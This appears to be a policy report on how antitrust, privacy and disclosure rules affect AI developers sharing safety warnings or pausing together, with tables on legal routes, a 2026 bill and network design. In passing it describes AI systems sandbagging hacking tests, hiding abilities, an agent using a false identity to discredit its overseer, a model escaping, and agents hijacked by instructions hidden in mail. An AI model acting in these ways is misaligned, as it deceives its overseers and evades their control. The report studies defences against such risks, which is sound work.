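Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement between at least two companies, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model does not violate Section 1. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer it from the companies' behavior.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can respond that it also helps competition, perhaps by enabling a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

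A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, including fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. Courts do not consider why the companies made these agreements or whether anyone benefited. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the damages, whether or not the violation was per se, and the Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes.

### When exchanging information breaks the law

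Companies can break Section 1 of the Sherman Act just by exchanging information. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told each other on request what they had last charged particular customers. Although they had not agreed to charge the same prices, the Supreme Court found a violation because a few companies dominated the market, their boxes were interchangeable, and the exchange tended to keep prices uniform.

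The Court was more lenient in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), which concerned plasterboard makers who telephoned rivals to check the prices they were offering. It said that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can even make a market more competitive. It said judges should look at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

Courts look at how recent and specific the shared data is, and whether the public can see it. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court considered these factors when it allowed a lawsuit to proceed against 14 oil companies that had exchanged detailed salary data. Current, detailed figures that only employers can see are the most worrying, because they help employers hold down pay without helping employees bargain.

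There are only a few leading AI developers, as there were only a few box makers, so a court would look closely at what they told each other. But sharing a jailbreak doesn't reveal what the sender charges or plans to sell. The greater danger is that a harmless exchange could be used as evidence of an anticompetitive agreement. If three companies discuss a flaw on Monday and all postpone their launches on Friday, a jury might conclude that they had agreed to the delay.

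### Why safety is a weak defence

Companies cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried this in the 1970s to defend its ethics code, which stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society said that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

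The ruling makes a joint pause much harder to defend than a shared warning. Sharing a jailbreak usually doesn't harm competition, so a company that does it has nothing to justify. Developers can also argue that joint testing gives customers better products, since safety is part of quality. But developers that agree to delay their models have to explain why customers should wait, and arguing that the race is too dangerous sounds much like the engineers' defence.

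Courts might treat AI differently. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) notes that an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies, which could make a judge more sympathetic to a pause with outside monitoring. But he doubts that a company's top lawyer would want to spend years in court testing this argument.

### Five cases, from safest to riskiest

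The table applies these rulings to five things AI developers might do. The ranking is a judgement, because no court appears to have ruled on an exchange of AI safety warnings.

| What the companies do | What rivals learn | Likely treatment | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak | Almost nothing about business plans | Rule of reason; violation unlikely | Leave out customers and products in development |
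| Share near misses | A little about internal procedures | Rule of reason; violation unlikely | Describe the cause and the repair, not the project |
| Share test results for unreleased models | What a competitor may soon sell | Rule of reason; depends on the detail | Report only the dangerous ability |
| Share release dates | Future competitive plans | Rule of reason, but strong evidence of a deal if launches then move | Don't share them |
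| Agree on a joint pause | Everyone's commitment to hold back | Possibly illegal per se | Decide separately, or get legal protection first |

Results for unreleased models are the hardest to classify. Suppose company A finds that its next model can help a beginner grow a dangerous pathogen. To test its own model for the same ability, company B needs to know only what the ability is and roughly how A measured it. If A sends its full results, including scores for coding and mathematics, B also learns how good A's competing product will be.

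Sharing release dates could relieve pressure on safety teams, but it could also weaken competition. If developer A is rushing to launch in March for fear that developer B will launch first, learning that B won't be ready until June could give A more time for testing. A could also raise its prices until June. In either case, customers would lose the benefit of the race.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement to stop could be illegal per se. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, but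 one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The commitments, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to it.

Developers can share a warning quickly if each decides independently how to respond. If developer A warns developer B, B can thank A, run its own tests and postpone its launch, but it should not tell A what it plans to do. B would also be wise to record its reasons for the delay at the time, in case someone later claims that it was part of a deal with A.

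### How companies can get legal reassurance

None of the existing ways to reduce antitrust risk suits an urgent AI warning very well:

| Route | What it offers | Speed | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 guidelines on collaboration | General explanation of how the agencies judged joint projects | Immediate while in force | Withdrawn in December 2024 |
| Justice Department business review or Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advisory opinion | The agency's view of a specific plan | Often months | Does not stop private lawsuits |
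| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and ordinary instead of triple damages | Companies must first set up a formal venture and notify the agencies | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance about sharing cyber threats | Immediate | Covers only cybersecurity and does not bind courts |
| Antitrust clause of the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Exemption for sharing cyber threats and related help | Immediate | Covers few AI safety findings and could soon lapse again |

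Even if the 2000 guidelines were still in force, they would give the largest developers limited reassurance. One of their "safety zones" covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, and a group of leading AI companies could easily exceed that. But lawyers could at least learn from the guidelines how officials would approach a joint project. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, criticizes the agencies for withdrawing the guidelines without a replacement and wants new guidance to cover AI safety. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to ProMarket.

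The agencies could move faster by copying what they did for cybersecurity. In 2014, they found that lawyers were advising companies not to share threat information with competitors. In a joint statement that April, they said antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", and explained that this information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies to information about jailbreaks and most near misses, so a similar statement on AI could be short, though it would not help much with a joint pause.

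An agency statement would not stop customers or state governments from suing, so Congress added the exemption in the 2015 Act, 20 months later, according to Schnabel and Crane's Just Security article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They suspect that the Act did little to change what was legal but made companies much more certain about it. In August 2026, they wrote that the agencies had still issued no guidance on sharing AI security risks.

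### What the 2026 bill would allow

A bill in Congress would extend the 2015 approach to AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, with a matching group in the House. It covers the potential for AI to do any of six things:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft, distillation or other means, or be developed or used by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
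- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make people lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health
- substantially weaken the ability of those responsible to monitor, contain or shut down the AI, including by deceiving them
- improve AI systems autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
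- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

Most urgent findings in AI safety, including stolen weights and models that hide their abilities, fit on this list. A jailbreak that helps with fraud or encourages suicide probably does not, but companies could still share it under ordinary antitrust law, where the risk is already low.

Under the bill, companies could share information or help each other with a covered risk without telling anyone beforehand. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, but only if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. The bill does not make them wait for an answer and sets no limit on how long the delay may last. The notice would be exempt from public records requests, so customers might not learn why a product was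 late.

Both kinds of cooperation must be for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an insubstantial part may serve another purpose. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. The Frontier Model Forum's members might need to tighten their agreement because it allows them to use a rival's information for the "safe development of models".

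If someone sues, the companies must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for safety. This protects the public from false claims of safety, but a company could still spend years in court before winning. The bill's protection for sharing does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. Oddly, this list does not mention the clause on joint delays, though a company would struggle to prove that it fixed prices exclusively for safety.

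The attorney general could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their purpose. The court could also stop companies that acted in good faith if the attorney general showed that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall.

### How the bill would apply to a hidden ability

Suppose company A discovers on Monday that its unreleased model recognises hacking tests and deliberately fails them. Company A tells companies B and C how to check for this. By Thursday, B has found the same problem in its own model.

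The finding is a covered risk because the model is deceiving the people who evaluate it. A can therefore send its warning at once, and B can send A a better test in return. But if A's message also asks when B plans to launch, a plaintiff could argue that security was not the exclusive purpose. If B's sales team uses the warning to win over A's customers, B loses its protection.

On Friday, all three want to hold back their new models for 60 days. They must send the Justice Department a notice that names the hidden hacking ability and the 60-day limit, and they can start the delay as soon as they send it. If they also agree to keep their older models' prices unchanged, that part is ordinary price-fixing.

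A subscriber then sues over the late products. The companies can produce their test results and the notice, but they have to convince the court that the delay was not partly a way to save money on computing. The attorney general might object that the delay gives a less careful foreign developer time to catch up. If a judge agreed that this made the overall risk worse, the court could order the companies to end the agreement, though each could still decide on its own to wait.

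The bill would remove only the antitrust problem. It would not protect A from a lawsuit by someone its model had harmed, or let A's employees disclose trade secrets without permission.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists 14 supporters, and Google is the only frontier developer among them. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. By early December, there was no public report that Congress had enacted either version.

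### Is an exemption necessary?

Supporters say antitrust law deters even cooperation that it would probably allow. Schnabel and Crane of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, argue that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at rival companies. They point to the Frontier Model Forum's caution about discussing distillation. Small companies may be even more hesitant because they have fewer lawyers.

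The evidence that antitrust law deters sharing is mostly indirect. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm is collaborations that never happen, which makes it hard to measure. Much of the testimony comes from companies that would benefit from an exemption, or from their employees speaking off the record. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well. The Forum's members have also exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption. Antitrust law therefore seems to slow and narrow sharing more than it prevents it.

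The argument became much more heated in September, when it moved from sharing information to slowing development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to coordinate a slower pace of development. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. Both could be right, since companies can already hold many safety conversations but would need much stronger protection to agree on a slowdown. A waiver from the administration alone would offer limited protection, because officials can promise not to sue but can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

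Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration was hostile to the request, which it called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a barrier against competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Yet he had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he may still favour new guidance. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies.

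Some critics want safety talks without an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and propose their own structure for the talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could suit the companies already ahead, especially if it made investors less willing to fund newcomers. It could also save every participant money on computing while customers kept paying the same subscription price.

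For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts in November about an exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety, but thought it might help if the Justice Department and the FTC promptly answered companies' requests for advice. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many held each view.

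However, the Chamber asked about companies that slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. The comments from Ferguson and Hawley and the "moat-digging" charge were also mainly about a slowdown. None of this is strong evidence against an exemption for sharing warnings. The bill's sponsors may have made that less controversial exemption harder to pass by putting both activities in one bill. Congress could separate the two and protect the sharing of warnings while it debates pauses.

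Supporters of the combined bill reasonably reply that some dangers need more than information. If several American companies have similar models and only one restricts access to prevent distillation, copiers can use the other companies' models. Schnabel and Crane argue that companies would have to limit access together, which could look like an illegal restriction on output. Their argument supports creating some legal route to joint action, but warnings don't have to wait until Congress agrees on one. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its competitors. He thinks such a law is unlikely soon.

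### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies agreed to slow development, mostly on the day Amodei published his essay, when the leaders of the other three publicly supported his proposals. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

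The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must include facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone. Executives who publicly call a slowdown a good idea have not necessarily promised to slow down. OpenAI paused training two days after the plaintiffs sued, but it had an obvious independent reason, since one of its models had just escaped. The plaintiffs could investigate the private safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that autumn, but only if the judge lets the case proceed. They would also have to show that a slowdown harmed competition.

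No ruling had been publicly reported by early December. The suit does not challenge the exchange of jailbreaks or incident reports, so even a victory for the subscribers would not make such warnings illegal, though it could make lawyers more cautious about them. An internal message that discusses both a dangerous flaw and a possible delay would be awkward to explain in court, which is another reason to discuss the two subjects separately.

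### Europe and the United Kingdom

An American exemption would not protect a company in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and the UK's Competition Act 1998 has a similar rule. Under either law, a company can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Competitors can break the rules by exchanging future prices or production plans at a single meeting, and a company that listens without objecting may also be liable. Sharing technical warnings is much safer, as it is in the United States.

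European law gives companies a somewhat clearer way to defend an agreement. They can justify it if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Joint safety research could meet these conditions, but a pause by all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last one. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, Europe's top antitrust official has argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, and a senior American official wanted to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

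Since 2023, Britain's competition authority has offered companies informal advice on joint environmental projects, with protection from fines if they consult it and deal with its concerns. It could make the same offer for joint work on AI safety without waiting for a new law.

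## How can confidential or dangerous details be shared safely?

Even when antitrust law permits a warning, sharing it can expose a customer, break a contract or give a stranger the information needed to attack a model. Developers can avoid much of this risk by sending different details to different people and leaving the most sensitive ones out of the first message.

### Legal limits besides antitrust

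| Limit | What it can block | What companies can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and contracts | Details that belong to a supplier, customer or outside tester; careless sharing can also end the legal protection of a company's own secrets | Sign confidentiality agreements, and write permission for safety warnings into supplier contracts |
| Privacy law | Users' names, chat logs and payment details | Share only the identifiers needed to find an account |
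| Freedom-of-information laws | Candid reports to officials, because journalists and rivals can request copies | Mark trade secrets, and use channels that a statute exempts |
| Classification | Intelligence for engineers without clearances, and some weapons information | Get a few staff cleared, and ask for unclassified versions |
| Export controls | Controlled technical data for foreign nationals, even those working in a US office | Decide which staff may receive it, and obtain licences |
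| Securities law | Casual sharing of news that could move a share price, such as a theft of weights | Record who knows, and bar them from trading |
| Lawsuits | Frank written analysis, because opponents can demand it in court | Send facts, and keep lawyers' advice separate |

Most of these limits concern details that a first warning can omit, although a warning about a hostile account has to identify it.

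Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because the US government treats data on their design as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A tester who got such data out of a chatbot could therefore break the law by emailing the transcript to a rival developer, although the courts have never settled how far this rule binds private citizens.

Securities law can also shorten the time available for private warnings. A company listed in the US generally has four business days to announce a cyber incident once it decides the incident is material to investors.

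The risk of lawsuits is the hardest limit on sharing to plan around. Both the sender and the recipient of a warning can be sued, and a company that ignores a warning leaves a record that it knew of the danger. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, so a company that receives a warning has good legal reasons to act on it.

### When the warning teaches the attack

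An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. For example, an engineer can use the text of a jailbreak to reproduce the flaw, but a criminal can use the same text to exploit it. The sender can reduce the danger by separating information about the problem's existence, its severity, how to fix it and how to exploit it.

In March 2026, Google warned of an attack that its researchers had discovered, but didn't reveal how to carry it out. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that breaking the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies would take a future quantum computer about 20 times fewer physical qubits (the machine's basic components) than earlier estimates suggested. It also described the fix, which is to move to newer cryptography. Instead of the method, Google published a zero-knowledge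 proof, which lets others check that someone has a solution without seeing it.

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to forge a proof that appeared to beat Google's (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Two months after the announcement, a French researcher matched the secret method by combining ideas from Google's earlier papers.

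Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, gives three reasons why details don't stay secret once people know they are being withheld. The announcement draws people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn whom to threaten. Gidney, who found the original method, now favours publishing openly.

His conclusion applies less well to jailbreaks. Replacing the world's cryptography would take far longer than two months, but a developer can often block a jailbreak within days. AI developers can also prove a claim more simply, because a government institute can run the jailbreak and confirm that it works.

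A fix can also reveal the method of attack. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview could create working attacks from software flaws that were public but not widely patched. Developers that run models on their own servers have an advantage because they can repair a model before announcing anything.

Even news of a danger can be hazardous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. They advise choosing the form of disclosure that helps defenders most compared with attackers. The best form depends on who the attackers are. A skilled state team would probably find a simple jailbreak unaided, but many unskilled people would not, so withholding its wording can help even when experts consider it obvious.

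Too much caution also does harm. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it, and withheld its genetic sequence. This limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins. If an AI developer keeps a frightening test result to itself, an error in that result could go uncorrected for just as long.

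### Labels, groups and embargoes

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of security response teams, defines them as follows:

- **RED:** only the individual recipients, such as the people in a meeting.
- **AMBER:** people in the recipient's organisation, and clients it protects, who need to know.
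- **AMBER+STRICT:** people in the recipient's organisation who need to know, but no clients.
- **GREEN:** the wider community, but not public channels.
- **CLEAR:** anyone.

An AI network would have to define "community" before using GREEN. Otherwise, under the standard, the term means the whole cybersecurity and defence community by default, which is far too large a group to share a working jailbreak with.

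The labels help prevent careless forwarding, but they don't encrypt a message or restrict what a recipient can do with it. They also don't override freedom-of-information laws, so a report marked RED that a company sends to a state office may still become public.

Other tools cover some of these gaps. Small need-to-know groups reduce the number of people who could leak a method. A hub that removes names protects the sender from embarrassment, though less reliably because there are so few frontier developers. Limits on use, like those in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement or GISAID's access terms, are meant to stop recipients from exploiting a contributor's work.

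Embargoes, like the one for Spectre and Meltdown, protect users while developers prepare repairs. Trail of Bits says that current best practice is to wait another 30 days after releasing a patch before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it. A company that runs a model on its own servers may not need those extra days. For a freely downloadable model, there is no obvious point at which to end an embargo, because nobody can repair the copies people already have.

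### Comparing suspicious accounts without revealing them

Suppose companies A and B each have a list of accounts they suspect of distillation. They want to know which accounts appear on both lists without revealing the rest.

The obvious method is for the companies to swap hashes and look for matches, but B could use the hashes to recover phone numbers on A's list. Hashing turns an email address or phone number into a scrambled code, and the same input always produces the same code. B can therefore hash every possible ten-digit number and compare the results with A's list. There are only ten billion such numbers, and a good graphics card can hash them all in less than a minute.

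This weakness featured in a 2022 FTC case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. According to Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn’t Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024), the FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

Private set intersection is a better method. In the toy version below, numbers stand for accounts. A's list contains 12 and 20, and B's contains 20 and 45. A chooses the secret number 3 and B chooses 7.

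1. Each company raises its account numbers to the power of its secret number, divides by 101 and keeps only the remainder. For A, 20³ is 8,000, which leaves 21.
2. The companies exchange these remainders.
3. Each does the same calculation on the other's remainders, using its own secret number, and returns the results in the same order.

| | A's account 12 | A's account 20 | B's account 20 | B's account 45 |
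|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the owner's calculation | 11 | 21 | 33 | 70 |
| After the other company's calculation | 29 | **82** | **82** | 4 |

The 82s match because the two calculations give the remainder of 20²¹ in either order. Each company now knows that account 20 is on both lists. In a real system, the numbers are hundreds of digits long, so B cannot work backwards from A's remainders, and it cannot test guesses without A's secret number.

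B could still cheat by adding guesses to its list before the exchange. The companies can make this harder by limiting the lists' length and keeping records that an auditor can check. The method also misses an attacker who uses a different email address at each company, so payment details may work better. A match shows only that both companies suspect the same account, so each still has to investigate before closing it.

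Privacy law may still apply. According to the National Law Review, the FTC does not accept that hashing makes data anonymous, but an EU court has ruled that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. The ruling would not cover the matches, since both companies can identify those users.

### A channel that intruders can't read or imitate

An intruder in a company's email system can read warnings about the intrusion and reply to them. AI agents make this risk more worrying. In the UK AISI test, an agent used a false identity to discredit the student who had caught it. An agent with access to a safety team's inbox could similarly tell a rival developer that its warning was a false alarm.

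Members can guard against forged messages by exchanging cryptographic keys in person. Each message then carries a digital signature that only the sender's private key can produce. Signatures expose messages sent from a fake address, but not those sent by an intruder who controls the sender's computer. Members therefore also need a second means of contact that doesn't depend on company systems, such as a separate phone, with the numbers kept on paper.

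Anyone who receives a disruptive request, such as one to shut down a service, should call the sender on one of those numbers and never on a number in the message. AI can imitate voices, so it would be safer if a second known person also confirmed the request. These checks take a few minutes. If a warning only involves running a test, the recipient can act on a valid signature alone, since a forgery would waste little more than an afternoon.

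Genuine warnings can also be dangerous to open. A report about hijacked agents may contain the text that hijacked them, and an AI agent that sorts the recipient's mail might follow the instructions in that text. Senders should put such text in a separate encrypted file, and recipients should open it on an isolated machine.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose company A finds a jailbreak that makes its released model give useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The jailbreak works in 14 of 50 attempts, and without it the model refuses every time.

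The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing general methods and results, but sharing detailed threat scenarios and analysis only within trusted networks. Specific vulnerabilities would go only to people who need them to make a decision, until the developer fixes them or a set period passes, such as 12 months. The brief's examples of such people do not include rival developers, but they should include a rival whose model may have the same flaw. The Forum's members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, so they already seem to share more than the brief recommends.

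Company A could divide the finding like this:

| | Rival's safeguard engineer | Government tester | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Type of jailbreak, success rate and exact prompts, without the model's answers | The same, plus the answers, the model's name and any sign of real misuse | Nothing |
| After the repair | A's filter and its test results | Remaining weaknesses and the results of A's search for misuse | Dates of discovery and repair, level of risk and a general description |
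| Withheld | Training data, other test scores and, if A prefers, its name | Training data, unless the tester needs it | Prompts and answers |

The engineer doesn't need the answers to see whether her own model refuses, but the government tester needs them to judge how much they would help an attacker. Details of the training data could help the tester work out what else the model may have learned, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that disclosing them increases security and intellectual-property risks.

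The prompts should probably be marked AMBER+STRICT, with an added rule that only the safeguard team may open them. Under RED, the engineer couldn't show them to the colleague who has to write the filter.

Experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a similar division, with general insights for a wide audience and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted each body's access to depend on its security clearance or legal mandate.

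### What secrecy costs the public

The same precautions can help a company hide its mistakes. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called this the kind of responsible disclosure security researchers had long wanted, but said the public could not judge the decision. Anthropic had published how often contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist.

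Anthropic (2026) has since answered part of this complaint on a public dashboard. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them. The firms work for Anthropic, and the company gives priority to serious flaws, so the 94.2 percent rate may not apply to all of the model's findings. But the dashboard shows that a company can publish useful numbers without revealing unpatched flaws.

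Outside reviews also require a choice about how much to disclose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range from complete silence, through confirming that a review took place, to detailed public reports. Confirmation alone offers little reassurance, because a company could cite a review that went badly. A short summary would be a better minimum, with an outside reviewer deciding whether each deletion protects the public or only the company.

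Secrecy should also end on a set date unless someone outside the company agrees to extend it. Anthropic's dashboard offers a way to check what a company held back. Before Anthropic notifies a software maintainer, it publishes only a hash of the finding and a date. It adds the severity after sending the report, and names the project and type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then hash the published details and check that the result matches the original hash. Hashing works better here than for phone numbers because a long technical report is much harder to guess.

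AI developers could do the same with warnings to rivals by publishing a hash of each warning on the day they send it. This would stop a company from secretly rewriting a warning after an accident, but it would not reveal a warning that the company never recorded.

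## How would such a network be set up and kept working?

Someone has to keep an AI safety network's contact list current, check its warnings and decide who may join. The members could do this among themselves, pay an industry body to do it, or leave it to a government.

### Direct links, an industry hub or a government hub

If every member stays in touch with every other, n members need n(n − 1)/2 direct links, so ten members need 45 and twenty need 190. If they all communicate through a central hub, ten members need only ten links. One contract can cover everybody in either case, so the hub mostly saves upkeep. If each of ten companies replaces its contact person every two years, there are five changes a year on average. Direct links would require 45 updates a year, because each change has to reach nine other companies, while a hub would require only five.

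| | Direct links | Industry-run hub | Government-run hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links for ten members | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Closest example | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models | Frontier Model Forum | CISA's procedure for AI cyber reports |
| Main strength | Speed between people who know each other | Can check and anonymise warnings, and cannot fine anyone | Access to intelligence and to companies outside the industry body |
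| Weak point | Staff turnover | Capture by the large firms that fund it | Fear of the regulator |
| Partial remedy | Deputies and regular calls | Independent board | Law against using voluntary reports for enforcement |

Each direct link also depends on both companies staying interested. After their 2025 tests, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models again, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

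The American government's hub, the AI-ISAC, is still a plan. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called it the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, proposes using existing centres to save time. These could probably handle stolen keys and hostile accounts immediately, but they have little practice in judging whether a model deceived its testers.

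A shared hub backed up by direct contacts looks best. The hub could be funded by industry and have an independent board, and government testing institutes could join without owning it. It could carry most warnings, but members would also keep a few direct phone numbers so they could still reach each other if it failed. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place to start, since its members have already signed an agreement. *AI Integrity* objects that the Forum's exchange lacks government participation and legal protection. The Forum says it is exploring how to share information with government partners, which would address the first objection but not the second.

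### What has to exist beforehand

Every member needs a named contact and deputies. If the contact answers 80 percent of urgent calls, one call in five fails. With one equally reachable deputy, both are unavailable 4 percent of the time, and with two deputies, all three are unavailable 0.8 percent of the time. These figures assume that one person's absence doesn't make another's more likely, which won't hold at Christmas or during a big conference. Having deputies in other time zones makes it less likely that everyone is unavailable at once.

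Members also need a signed agreement that newcomers can join without renegotiating it, and a list of message types that lawyers have cleared in advance. The list could include jailbreaks without customer details, failed safety tests and attackers' network addresses. Lawyers would still have to review scores from unreleased models each time. Gekker and colleagues want such boundaries to be precise enough to guide people who report, but flexible enough to change with the risks.

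Severity levels tell the recipient how fast to move. The times below are a suggestion, not an existing standard.

| Level | Example | Recipient acknowledges within | Recipient starts checking within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Someone is copying model weights, or agents are breaking into real systems | 15 minutes, by phone | 1 hour |
| Urgent | A jailbreak gives usable help with a biological weapon | 2 hours | 1 day |
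| Important | A widely used deception test has stopped working | 1 working day | 1 week |
| Routine | A near miss with a known cause | 1 week | Next monthly call |

None of this saves time if the duty officer must then wait for a chief executive to approve a warning. The officer should be able to send any cleared message once a colleague agrees, and tell the executives at the same time. Some of these messages will be wrong, and the company can correct them later. Putting this authority in writing would also protect the sender. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed safety staff shows how risky it can be to talk to outsiders under unclear rules.

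Members also need to use the channel for routine communication. They could discuss near misses on a monthly call, and the hub could send an unannounced test message one night each quarter to see who answers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments need the same "habit of talking".

The network needs staff and money. Gekker and colleagues consulted leaders and experts, who ranked information sharing second among AI security priorities for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues suggest charging membership fees and tying benefits to contributions so that members don't free-ride. However, a strict quota would encourage worthless submissions, and a small developer may have nothing to report. The hub could instead accept other work, such as reproducing someone else's finding. It should send emergency warnings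 even to members who contribute nothing.

### How many warnings would be false?

Real dangers are rare, so even a good test can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the members' safety teams examine 1,000 odd results a year, and 20 of them (2 percent) reveal a real danger to other companies. The teams' tests flag 90 percent of the real dangers, but also 10 percent of the harmless results. That gives 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is real:

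P(real | alert) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16 percent

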